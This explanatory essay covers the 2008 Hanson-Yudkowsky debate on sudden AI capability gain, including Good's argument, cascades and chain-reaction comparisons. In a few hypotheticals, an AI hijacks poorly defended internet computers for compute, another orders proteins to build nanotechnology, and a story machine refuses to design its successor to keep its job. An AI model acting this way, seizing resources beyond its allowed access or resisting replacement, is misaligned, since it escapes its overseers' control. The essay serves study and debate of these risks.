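# Recursion, Cascades and Insight as Mechanisms of Accelerating Capability Gain

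## What are the five mechanisms, and what was the debate about?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical series of improvements in which smarter machines design still smarter ones, until they far surpass human ability. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea and gave the standard argument for it in 1965. In late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated a stronger version, in which a single AI goes from unremarkable to more powerful than everything else on Earth within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky named five sources of sudden gain that could make this happen: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and "magic", his term for things a smarter mind could do that less smart minds cannot predict.

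### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument from there is short:

1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
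3. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" follows.
4. Human intelligence ends up far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, so he needed a separate reason to think anyone would build one. His reason was economic. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since the usual way of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the price, though he gave no calculation for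 that figure.

He also considered an idea from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment.

Good's timing was wrong. Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), quotes him as thinking it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. His guess about how it would be built, as a vast artificial neural network that learns from positive and negative reinforcement, has held up better.

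Step 3 is the weak point. A machine that can design a better machine might make it much better or barely better, and might take a day or a decade. If each generation is 10% better than the last and takes equally long to design, ability grows exponentially. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total improvement never exceeds twice the first. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no rates. He also didn't consider whether it would happen in one machine, one country or everywhere at once, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly argued about.

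### The 2008 exchange

Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky was a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The institute later collected their posts, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

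Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that each help to improve the others. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The next day he gave a real example. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart led a team that tried to build computer tools for making better computer tools, and it produced the mouse, hypertext and an early form of video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools, and he asked why a small team with an AI should do better.

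On 18 November Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that long-run historical trends were only suggestive. They differed modestly on which kind would come first. Hanson expected emulations, which are computer models of scanned human brains, and Yudkowsky expected AI that people had designed and coded directly. (Neither describes today's language models well, because they get most of their abilities from training on data.) They disagreed much more about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it under 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it over 10%.

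Yudkowsky's own statement, on 1 December, sounds more confident than 10%. He thought a fast, local increase in capability, which he called "AI go FOOM", was "likely" at some point in the development of AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint his definitions. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "FOOM" meant far smarter than anything else around, enough to deliver in a short time technology that would take humans decades. His example was full molecular nanotechnology, which the AI would reach by ordering custom proteins over the internet from a laboratory that delivers in 72 hours. "Local" meant that this would happen in one system or project while the rest of the world stayed roughly where it was.

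Hanson started from the history of growth. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), an article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, he divided the human past into three eras, each with its own fairly steady rate. Hunters and gatherers went from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people in two million years, which means a doubling every quarter of a million years or so. Farmers doubled every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. Since the industrial revolution the world economy has doubled about every 15 years, another 60-fold speed-up. If a further transition followed the pattern, Hanson wrote, the economy would soon double in somewhere between a week and a month. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 actually gives about three months and three weeks, but the conclusion is startling either way.)

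So Hanson accepted that growth could be rapid, but he doubted that one project could grow that fast alone. A tractor or a computer has many parts, and even a large gain in one part usually improves the whole only a little. Most of the small gains come from the people who build and use a thing. A whole economy has more parts, builders and users than anything else, so it should improve most smoothly. Hanson saw little sign of any single technology's effect in the figures for world output between 1950 and 2003.

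He also thought that each new growth mode had favoured its pioneers less than the one before, and Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, gave three possible causes:

- Fewer generations now fit into one doubling time, so a head start lasting a given share of a doubling covers fewer of them.
- People have become better at sharing information, so a new idea can spread by copying. Earlier its holders had to displace everyone else.
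- Economies depend on one another over larger areas. Britain started the industrial revolution and gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a good deal on outsiders.

Hanson conceded that the point about generations depends on how long a generation lasts. This matters because software can copy itself far faster than people can raise children. He considered the trends towards sharing and interdependence more robust.

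Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong kind of evidence. He compared it to Moore's law, the long-running regular growth in the power of computer chips, which human engineers produced while thinking at human speed. If better-designed minds running a million times faster replaced those engineers, he saw no reason for the old pattern to continue. He said progress should then speed up, but he would not say by how much. Hanson was not very confident in the trend himself, and gave a probability of a quarter to a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. He objected to Yudkowsky's method because it used concepts that Yudkowsky had worked out for himself and that hardly anyone else had tested, whereas Hanson relied on concepts that thousands of economists had tried on many cases.

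### Optimization and the five levels

The central concept on Yudkowsky's side was optimization, by which he meant a search through a huge number of possibilities for the few that rank high on some goal. If you took a car apart and jumbled the pieces at random, the result would almost certainly not travel at all. Arrangements that travel as well as the car did are a tiny target, and the smaller the target an optimizer can hit, the more powerful it is. Natural selection is one such process, and its target is organisms that copy themselves efficiently. Human planning and invention are others. Yudkowsky admitted that this description is only approximate, because neither evolution nor people pursue consistent goals.

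How quickly a search gets anywhere depends, on his account, on how many good options lie near the place where it is looking, on how much computing power and other resources it can spend, and on how well it uses them. The last of these depends on the design of the mind that does the searching. But an earlier search produced that mind. To keep track of what is improving what, Yudkowsky sorted the whole business into five levels, with boundaries that he called semi-arbitrary. His example was a human programmer whose task is to write a program that plays chess:

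- The object level is the particular problem, here the chess program.
- Knowledge is what the programmer knows about chess and about search trees, the branching sets of moves and replies that such programs explore.
- Metaknowledge is knowledge about how to find things out, or how to go about solving programming problems in general. Science and mathematics are the grand examples.
- The cognitive level is the working of the programmer's brain, which does an enormous amount of labour out of the programmer's sight.
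- The metacognitive level is whatever designed the brain. For humans that is natural selection.

Given the same task, an AI more sophisticated than any that existed in 2008 would also draw on knowledge, metaknowledge and its own cognitive algorithms. It would differ at the metacognitive level, where human programmers take the place of natural selection.

Suppose the AI is instead asked to find a better way than X to store and retrieve memories, and its own memory runs on X. To the AI, this is an object-level problem of the same kind as chess. But if it solves the problem, it can install the solution in itself. The process that designs the AI's mind is then the same process that solves its everyday problems. Humans invented writing and science, and each discovery helped with later ones, but they have never been able to redesign their own brains.

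### The five mechanisms

Yudkowsky described cascades, cycles and insight in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (24 November 2008), and recursion and "magic" the next day. He offered all five as reasons to expect discontinuities, and called the list somewhat ad hoc.

A cascade is a chain of different advances, each of which makes the next easier to reach. Someone who learns to drive can take a job in the next town, and the wages pay for evening classes that lead to a better job. In Yudkowsky's historical example, farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debt, which led to writing.

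A cycle is a repeatable process whose output becomes its next input. A savings account is a cycle if the saver leaves the interest in it. Yudkowsky regarded cycles as very regular cascades, and used a nuclear chain reaction as his model.

An insight is a piece of abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. A child who understands that letters stand for sounds can read words that nobody has taught her. One insight can lead to another, but insights do not cycle. Repeating Newton's work, for example, would not produce a calculus that is twice as powerful.

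In recursion, a system uses its abilities to improve the machinery that produces them. The closest everyday example is probably a student who works out a better way to study, and so learns the next subject faster and perhaps finds the next improvement sooner. But the student's brain keeps its old design, and on Yudkowsky's account that design is what matters.

Unforeseeable capabilities, called "magic" in the original list, are things a smarter mind could do that less smart minds cannot predict. A dog at the vet, for example, cannot work out what the injection is for. Yudkowsky argued that an AI smarter than its designers, and looking for ways to improve itself, might find larger improvements than they could imagine. This is less a process than a reason to distrust confident forecasts of any kind.

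The five mechanisms differ in whether the same step repeats, whether the step changes whatever makes the improvements, and whether anyone can predict the step.

| Mechanism | Does the step repeat? | Does it change the improver? | Can people foresee it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cascade | No, each advance is a different one | Sometimes, as a side effect | Rarely; Yudkowsky thought it very hard to predict what will cascade |
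| Cycle | Yes | Not usually | Yes, if someone can measure the gain per round |
| Insight | No | It adds knowledge and leaves the underlying machinery alone | Hardly at all before someone has it |
| Recursion | The task repeats, but each round needs a new improvement | Yes, by definition | Only roughly |
| Unforeseeable capabilities | Unknown | Unknown | No, by definition |

The categories overlap. If an AI discovers a general principle of AI design and uses it to rebuild itself, that is both an insight and a case of recursion, and it may also start a cascade. The list is also incomplete, and by 1 December Yudkowsky had added two more reasons to expect uneven progress. One was roughness, meaning that good options may be common in one part of the search and rare in another, so progress can speed up and slow down even when effort is steady. The other was a resource overhang, a large stock of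 something useful, such as computing power, that becomes available all at once.

### Four conclusions that people run together

People who talk about an intelligence explosion usually make four claims: that AI will eventually far exceed human ability, and that it will do so fast, with a jump, and in one place. The LessWrong wiki entry *Recursive self-improvement* combines the last three by describing a "hard takeoff" as a gain that is fast, abrupt and local. But some of these claims can be true while others are false. AI might pull far ahead of people by gaining a little every year for two centuries. An ability that doubles every month grows fast without a jump. A jump can also occur during slow progress, when ten flat years end in one large step. And one project might edge ahead of its rivals over decades, which would be local but not fast.

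Evidence therefore has to be matched to the right claim. For instance, if rival laboratories reproduce each other's advances within months, that is evidence against the "in one place" claim, but not evidence that the field as a whole is slow.

Good argued for eventual superiority, and the word "explosion" suggests speed. Yudkowsky held all four. Hanson accepted a good deal of this. He expected an economy that doubles in weeks, and he expected the change to come with little warning. But he thought the abrupt change would be in the rate of growth, and that capabilities would then climb along the new, steeper curve across the whole economy. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he argued that this would not require machines smarter than people. Machines that could do most important mental work as well as humans would be enough, because manufacturers can produce computers much faster than parents and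 schools can produce workers.

Hanson rejected the local version. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later description of the typical scenario, in which one AI system and a small supporting team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in software architecture and apply it to the system.

Yudkowsky wrote that most critics objected to "fast" and that Hanson objected to "local". This is slightly too simple, because Hanson wrote on 30 November, in another post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, that the speed was the hardest part to believe, and gave a doubling in an hour as an example. But his reason also concerned location, since at that rate the whole thing would be over before any other team could react. Hanson thought a doubling time of a week to a month was possible, which is roughly 170 to 700 times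 longer and would give competitors at least some time to notice, copy and trade.

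## Can one advance unlock enough others to look like a jump?

A cascade can look like a jump even when nobody is searching any harder than before. Yudkowsky's main example was the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and, by the figure he used, share 95% of their DNA, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. He didn't think a single improvement explained the gap. His guess, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, was that one thing led to another:

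1. Chimpanzees can model one another to some extent, which means guessing what another animal knows and wants. In the human line this ability improved.
2. Animals that were better at modelling others became better at modelling themselves.
3. Self-modelling supported recursion, which here probably means nesting one thought inside another.
4. Nested thoughts made language possible.
5. Language led to politics, and politics rewarded individuals who could outwit their rivals.
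6. Wit became attractive to mates, which pushed the same abilities further.

He ended the list with "or something" because fossils don't show the order in which things happened. He argued that each improvement brought others within reach, and that in chimpanzees the process never started.

On this account, natural selection did not speed up. An invented example shows how a steady search can still produce a jump. Suppose a searcher tests 100 options a year, and one option in 10,000 is an improvement, so it finds one improvement per century. Then one of these opens up a region where one option in 500 is an improvement. Still testing 100 a year, the searcher now finds one every five years. If the region holds 20 improvements, the searcher collects in one century what would otherwise have taken 2,000 years. It then goes back to one per century, unless something it found has opened another rich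 region. On a chart of the last 10,000 years, the century with 20 improvements looks like a vertical step. Yudkowsky described this kind of jump by saying that humans "fell up the stairs".

Steps 5 and 6 work a little differently from the others. Politics mainly made wit more advantageous, rather than easier to evolve. Total selection pressure may have stayed the same while its direction changed, which matters for the main objection to the example.

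Yudkowsky expected ideas to cascade more easily than genes do. People who find a good idea deliberately look for others near it, whereas evolution only produces variations on what already exists. The amount of selection is also limited in evolution, so if an animal breeds successfully because of one trait, there is less room for selection on another.

### Farming

Yudkowsky's second case was farming. Hanson cared about farming because the economy then grew so much faster. Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much useful thought, especially before writing, and he was more interested in what farming led to. Farmers stay in one place and do the same things every year, so they can trade repeatedly with the same partners. Repeated trade led to debts, people with debts wanted records, and record-keeping led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses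 and cities, which could support specialists. Yudkowsky suspected that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject adds more than a hundred farmers who think about it now and then.

Farming is a messier example than the first, because human societies also became better at finding things out. Human brains were the same as before, but there were more people, some of them now thought for a living, and writing preserved what they discovered. Hanson questioned whether changes of this kind caused the historical speed-ups. The farming case therefore shows one advance leading to very different ones, but it can't show what a cascade does when the improver stays the same.

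Hanson read the same history as a long accumulation of small innovations. In the UberTool post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he wrote that storms of mutual improvement among tools usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had a large and lasting effect on world growth rates. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes industrialization the same way, as a process in which gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to railways over decades, with no single moment when industrialization happened.

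The archaeology fits this gradual account. According to *Domestication and Agriculture are the Outcome of Plant Gene-Human Culture Coevolution*, people domesticated plants and animals and took up irrigation and fertilizers one after another, over hundreds or thousands of years. Modern plant breeding moved much faster. Biologists published the structure of DNA in 1953, and working genetically modified crops followed within a few decades.

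Hanson's and Yudkowsky's claims are compatible. A chain of advances that takes three thousand years looks like a sudden step on a chart of two million years, but is imperceptible to anyone living through it. Yudkowsky's two cases provide little evidence about progress over weeks or hours, because both show progress that was fast compared with the extremely slow progress before it.

### The last gear

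On 2 December 2008 Yudkowsky suggested another explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees. General intelligence may be like a machine that does little until someone adds the last gear, so that a few final changes turn a fairly good design into an extremely good one. Nearly all the gain would then come at the end, rather than building up over many advances as it does in a cascade.

He called the evidence for this only light, and gave several reasons:

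- Several million years is long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the gap could be the sum of a cascade after all. Against that, he noted that the gross anatomy of the two brains has not diverged very much, and that human artefacts became much more sophisticated quite suddenly, some tens of thousands of years ago.
- Evolution cannot literally have added a missing gear. An engineer can build a machine around a part that has not arrived yet, but every ancestor of ours had to work as an animal. So anyone who believes in a final set of changes has to explain what they were. Yudkowsky's leading candidate was the brain's ability to model or control itself.
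- The last change might have been in motivation. If our ancestors simply became more curious, AI developers should not expect a matching jump. They should expect AI to be useful earlier than the evolutionary record suggests.
- None of this may apply to AI systems, because programmers build them and evolution doesn't.

Comparing brain sizes also leaves open whether a little more brain can suddenly produce much more intelligence. Alexander, setting out Yudkowsky's side, notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second step led to spaceships. In *New report*, a 2013 post announcing a longer paper, Yudkowsky took the growth of human brains as evidence that extra brain had become more worthwhile for survival and reproduction, presumably because the wiring had improved. He warned against reading that growth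 as a direct measure of how intelligence scales with brain size.

### How much the chimpanzee comparison proves

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published the most influential reply in 2018, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) quotes at length. Christiano argues that chimpanzees were never selected mainly for technology, science or passing on culture. Those abilities greatly benefit groups over many generations, but evolution does not select for future benefits, and an individual gains very little by teaching the next generation. So it would be no surprise if some simple change could make chimpanzees much better at these things but had not been selected for. Once circumstances changed and the abilities became advantageous, they could improve very quickly.

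On this view, a process makes steady progress on whatever it selects for and can make sudden progress on everything else. AI developers select for usefulness, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise fairly steadily. Alexander compares the ape case to a company that has designed excellent products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from nearly nothing to millions, but such a jump is possible only if the company had previously neglected sales.

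Yudkowsky's answer, which Alexander also quotes, was that chimpanzees are of little use because they are not general. Human brains evolved to chip flint and outwit other humans, but they could also design a nuclear plant, though nothing had selected for that ability. He inferred that at some point in the range of possible designs, a modest change gives competence in a huge range of new subjects. He conceded that the curve should look "at least somewhat different" when people deliberately aim for generality.

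Ngo tried to work out which of them the biology supports, starting with why other animals have so little culture. One possibility is that culture is nearly worthless until copying is accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts on average for 1/(1 − p) links in a chain of learners. That is 10 links at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. When accuracy is already high, a small improvement therefore greatly increases what a group can accumulate. If this is why the human jump was so steep, then a breeder who had selected apes for culture from the beginning would have seen the same steep rise, and Christiano's reply is much weaker. A commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still rise smoothly. Ngo thought this a good point but expected accuracy to matter more where skills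 build on one another.

Ngo also doubted that developers would do much better than evolution at spotting simple, powerful changes. He put the probability that they will continually pursue all such changes at only 30%. AI researchers, for example, largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in the book *Perceptrons*. Developers of modern systems also choose a training task they can measure, let an optimization procedure work out the network's details, and hope that the resulting skills carry over to other work. The ability that matters most might therefore arise as a by-product, as it did in apes.

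Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that this misses the point. He said Christiano's argument depends on what evolution was selecting for, not on how well it searched. His example was a physicist who has to learn abstract algebra for a problem in relativity and picks it up unusually fast. The physicist makes a sudden leap in algebra but not in physics, which they were working on all along. Shah would expect smooth progress even from developers who searched as blindly as evolution, as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness.

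Christiano and Shah seem to have the stronger argument for abilities that developers measure directly, such as writing code. Their case is weaker for abilities that nobody tests until they appear. The ape comparison also tends to hide the fact that chimpanzees had no stock of culture to learn from, so being able to learn from one would have gained them little. Developers, by contrast, train language models on an enormous body of human writing, and the training has rewarded using it from the start. AI systems are therefore unlikely to repeat, in the same form, whatever jump apes made when they became able to absorb culture. Alexander said that Christiano had persuaded him not to give the comparison much weight.

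A separate objection is that, because of a selection effect, our own case is very weak evidence of how likely successful cascades are. Only an intelligent species can ask how it became intelligent, so every species that asks will find a successful cascade in its past, whether such cascades happen in half of all promising lineages or in one in a billion. Shah mentioned an extreme version in passing, in which evolution might have needed fifty mutations at once and got them by extraordinary luck, which we observe only because we would not otherwise be here. He did not think this had happened, and nobody in the exchange developed the idea.

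The objection is sound, because the fact that this happened once does not show that it is likely. But a brain quite like a chimpanzee's can still be turned into one that does physics, and AI developers, unlike evolution, know that this is possible and are looking for it.

### Weitzman's model of recombination

The economist Martin Weitzman modelled cascades mathematically in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as a research station crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. Each successful idea can then be combined with all the earlier ones. He concluded that growth is limited less by how many new ideas people can think of than by how many they can turn into something usable.

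The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of ideas. A stock of A ideas contains A(A − 1)/2 different pairs, so ten ideas make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and a thousand make 499,500.

Now imagine a laboratory that starts with 20 ideas, can test up to 1,000 pairs a year, and finds that one pair in ten yields a new idea. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Year | Ideas at start | Untested pairs | Pairs tested | New ideas |
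| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 190 | 190 | 19 |
| 2 | 39 | 551 | 551 | 55 |
| 3 | 94 | 3,630 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 194 | 16,980 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 5 | 294 | 40,330 | 1,000 | 100 |

For the first two years, the laboratory tests every available pair with time to spare, and each year's successes give it more pairs to test the next year. This is a cascade, and someone who saw only those years might well forecast an explosion. In the third year the laboratory reaches its testing limit. From then on it adds 100 ideas a year, a shrinking percentage of the stock. By the fifth year it can test only one in forty of the waiting pairs, so having more pairs would not increase the number of ideas it adds.

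Weitzman's own model is less rigid, because a richer economy can pay for more tests. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate it in a form that shows what happens. Let H be the number of new combinations in a period and R the amount spent on developing them. Each combination then gets R/H, and its chance of success, π(R/H), rises with the money spent on it. The number of new ideas is

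H × π(R/H).

As the stock of ideas grows, H grows much faster than the economy does, so R/H shrinks towards zero. For very small sums the chance of success is roughly proportional to the spending, say c × R/H for some constant c. Substituting that gives

H × c × R/H = cR.

Once combinations are plentiful, H cancels out, and the number of new ideas depends only on how much the economy spends on research and how productive that spending is. If research gets a fixed share of output, and output rises in step with knowledge, the result is exponential growth at a constant rate. Tsur and Zemel find that even this growth is not guaranteed when the economy chooses its research spending. An economy that starts with too little capital may never find research worth funding, or may give it up after a while, and it then stagnates.

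In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) models productivity growth as a search for better recipes, each a combination of ingredients, and finds it somewhat disappointing that combinations play so little part in the growth rate. N ingredients allow 2^N possible recipes, so ten give about a thousand and twenty give about a million. Jones relates that the economist George Akerlof, hearing in a seminar how many combinations exist, asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream. In the model, each recipe's quality is random, very good recipes are very rare, and people use only the best one they have found. In the simplest version, the best of a million recipes is only about twice as good as the best of a thousand. The rarity of good recipes thus offsets the exponential growth in possible ones, and productivity grows at the same rate as the number of ingredients researchers have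 worked through.

The results of these models depend on what the modellers assume. Jones mentions another combinatorial model, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, that avoids explosive growth only because they assume that extra combinations eventually stop helping. There is better evidence that recombination is common than that it speeds anything up. Jones cites a study of US patents which found that half of those granted in the 1800s combined earlier technologies in a new way, and that more than three quarters of recent ones do. The economist Teng asks whether recombination sustains progress or slows it down by crowding out fundamentally new ideas. The theory on this question is much more developed than the evidence.

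### A burst or a lasting acceleration?

If the improver stays the same, a cascade speeds up progress only temporarily, while good options are easy to find. Progress is then limited by the capacity to test them. After that, growth is at best steadily exponential, and only if testing capacity grows along with everything else. For the percentage growth rate itself to keep rising, each test would have to require fewer and fewer resources, or researchers would have to keep getting better at choosing what to test.

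Yudkowsky could object that good researchers don't test pairs at random. That is true, and choosing well makes the burst bigger. If half of the tests in the example succeeded, the laboratory would add 500 ideas a year instead of 100. But the rate would stay at 500 unless the laboratory improved its judgement again, and by then the improver itself is changing. Something like this probably happened with farming, which eventually produced writing and full-time scholars, and it may be why that cascade did not run out.

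A burst could still be enough for Yudkowsky's argument, because an AI that shot far past human ability and then levelled off would be just as hard to deal with as one that kept accelerating. How far a burst goes depends on how many easy improvements are available when it starts, and nobody has a way to count them in advance.

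## How does a nuclear chain reaction compare with self-improvement?

Because a cycle repeats the same step, one number can determine whether it dies out or grows. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started on 2 December 1942 in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. The reactor, which the physicists called a pile, was a stack of 57 layers of graphite bricks, many of them holding lumps of uranium.

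In fission, a uranium atom splits and releases neutrons. Some escape from the reactor, some are absorbed by other material, and some split more uranium atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. For self-improvement, k would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to.

### Below 1 and above 1

Cadmium strips held the reaction down by absorbing neutrons. According to *The First Reactor* (1982), the U.S. Department of Energy's history, the physicist George Weil pulled the last strip partway out at 10:37 a.m. The counters clicked faster and the pen on the chart recorder climbed. Fermi pointed to the place on the graph where the trace would level off, and a few minutes later it did. Weil pulled the strip out further, usually by a foot or six inches, and each time the trace climbed and then leveled off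 as Fermi had predicted. Then an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because someone had set its trip point too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At 3:25 p.m. he had Weil pull the strip out another foot and said that this time the trace would keep climbing. It climbed for 28 minutes, until Fermi stopped the reaction.

A simple sum explains the flat stretches. If k is 0.9, one fission causes 0.9 more on average, those cause 0.81, and so on. The total is

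1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k),

which comes to 10 when k is 0.9. It is 2 at 0.5, 100 at 0.99 and about 1,670 at 0.9994. Uranium atoms also split now and then without any help, so a pile always has a trickle of fresh neutrons, and below k = 1 each of them starts a chain that eventually ends. The trace therefore settles at a level proportional to the trickle multiplied by 1/(1 − k). Each time Weil moved the strip, it absorbed fewer neutrons, k rose, and the trace settled higher up.

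At k = 1 the sum has no limit. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, put k at about 1.0006 with all the cadmium out, so each generation of fissions was 0.06% larger than the one before. Doubling then takes ln 2 / ln 1.0006 generations, or about 1,155. Yudkowsky gave the doubling time as two minutes, which makes a generation about a tenth of a second long. (Fermi's report has the intensity doubling roughly every minute in one place and a "relaxation time" of about two minutes in another, so the true figure may be somewhat shorter.)

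The pile's intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing by a factor of about 16,000, but it reached only half a watt. In theory, another 28 minutes at that rate would have taken it to 8 kilowatts, and 28 more to 134 megawatts.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky drew his lesson from the pile's last layer. Adding the 57th layer barely changed k but greatly changed the result, so someone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong. If the same burst of neutrons starts in one pile with k at 0.9994 and in another with k at 1.0006, then after 100 generations, or about ten seconds, it has shrunk by 6% in the first and grown by 6% in the second. After 10,000 generations, or about 17 minutes, it has shrunk to 0.25% of its original size in the first and grown 400-fold in the second.

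### What set the pace

A tenth of a second is a long time for a neutron. Most neutrons come out at the moment of fission, and physicists call these prompt neutrons. A worked example in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, a training handbook, allows them 0.00005 seconds per generation. But 0.65% of the neutrons come out later, as fragments of the split atoms decay, with an average delay of 12.5 seconds. The average over all neutrons is

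0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.081 seconds,

and nearly all of it comes from the few late ones. A reactor course on nuceng.ca (2004) assumes prompt neutrons twenty times slower and still arrives at 0.085 seconds.

In a pile with k at 1.0006, prompt neutrons alone give a k of only about 0.994. A chain of prompt fissions therefore dies out after about 170 fissions on average, well within a second, and the reaction continues only because delayed neutrons keep starting new chains. This gave Fermi plenty of time to control the reaction. According to the U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the intensity took about four hours to double with the rod one centimetre beyond the critical position.

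Once k passes about 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction, and it grows much faster. A training text from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, gives an example in which k is about 1.2% above 1 and there are no delayed neutrons. The neutron level rises sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and nearly 500 million-fold in a tenth.

So k alone does not determine the speed. *Why AI may not foom*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this its first objection to the comparison, arguing that we cannot infer an AI's doubling time from the two-minute doubling time in uranium. If one round of self-improvement took a month, a k of 1.0006 would double the pace of improvement in 96 years. A k of 1.1 would double it in seven months, and a k of 2 in one month.

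### A compiler and a mouse

Yudkowsky applied the same sum to software. An optimizing compiler rewrites programs to do the same thing faster. It is a program too, so a programmer can run it on itself. Usually this helps only once, because the faster compiler makes the same optimizations and a second run produces an identical result.

Yudkowsky then imagined a compiler that has more possible optimizations to search through than it has time for, so that extra speed lets it find more of them. Suppose the first run makes it 20% faster. On the second run it does 20% more searching and, if the speed-up rises in proportion, ends up 20% × 1.2 = 24% faster than the original. The third run gives 20% × 1.24 = 24.8%, and the series converges to 25%. Here k is 0.2, and the final speed as a multiple of the original is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. A compiler that gained 50% on its first run would end up at double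 its original speed. To keep improving without limit, it would have to gain at least 100% on the first run. Yudkowsky admitted that assuming proportional gains was unrealistic, and the assumption probably overstates how much the compiler would improve.

Compilers have improved slowly even with people inventing the improvements. *Why AI may not foom* cites an estimate that compiler research between about 1970 and 2001 made typical programs 3.3 times faster if they worked mainly with whole numbers and 8.1 times faster if they worked mainly with decimals, or roughly 4% and 7% a year.

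Yudkowsky used the computer mouse to answer Hanson, who had asked why Engelbart's tools for making better tools did not take off. He supposed that a computer gave Engelbart's team a 10% advantage on various problems, some of which involved computers. But it didn't help with much of the work of improving computers, so k stayed below 1 and further progress still took large amounts of human labour. At a k of 0.1, the total gain would level off at about 11%. Yudkowsky wrote that we might have had "a situation on our hands" if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. He also pointed out that much of what the team learned was hard to keep from others.

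Hanson found 10% hard to believe, given how much more an office worker can do with a modern computer than without one. Yudkowsky answered that he was counting only the gains that go into making better tools, which can then make still better ones, and that office work mostly doesn't qualify. Those are the right gains to count, though 10% was still a guess. *Why AI may not foom* gives a reason to expect a low figure. If a programmer spends 5% of the day looking through existing code, a tool that makes this instant will speed up the whole job by only about 5%. Large gains require improvements to nearly every part of the work, because even a few parts that are hard to improve can limit the overall speedup.

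### More uranium, no new idea

Fermi's team raised k above 1 by adding another layer of the same materials. Yudkowsky thought an AI might cross a similar threshold by adding computing power, which he called a resource bonanza.

His example was an AI on a thousand processors that improves itself so slowly that it needs fifty years to make the changes it has already identified. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents more. If 10,000 times the computing power makes its search only ten times faster, the fifty years become five. Every later improvement also runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it has a larger effect and is more likely to lead to another improvement. Similarly, neutrons in a bigger pile follow the same physics, but each has more uranium to pass through before it can escape.

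The imaginary compiler shows how k could rise. If gains are still proportional, a machine six times as fast would make the first run's speed-up 120% instead of 20%. k would then be 1.2, and the series would never stop, even though the original code is the same.

More speed does not always raise k. If an AI would have found the same improvements on slower hardware, it just finds them sooner on faster hardware. Faster hardware raises k only if the search is limited, as with the compiler, or if the extra power makes each improvement more useful. Yudkowsky also made an exception for stupid programs, saying he would not fear Cyc, a huge hand-built collection of common-sense facts and rules, even on a computer the size of the Moon. A project that already uses a large share of the world's suitable computers also cannot multiply them by 10,000.

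### Where the comparison breaks down

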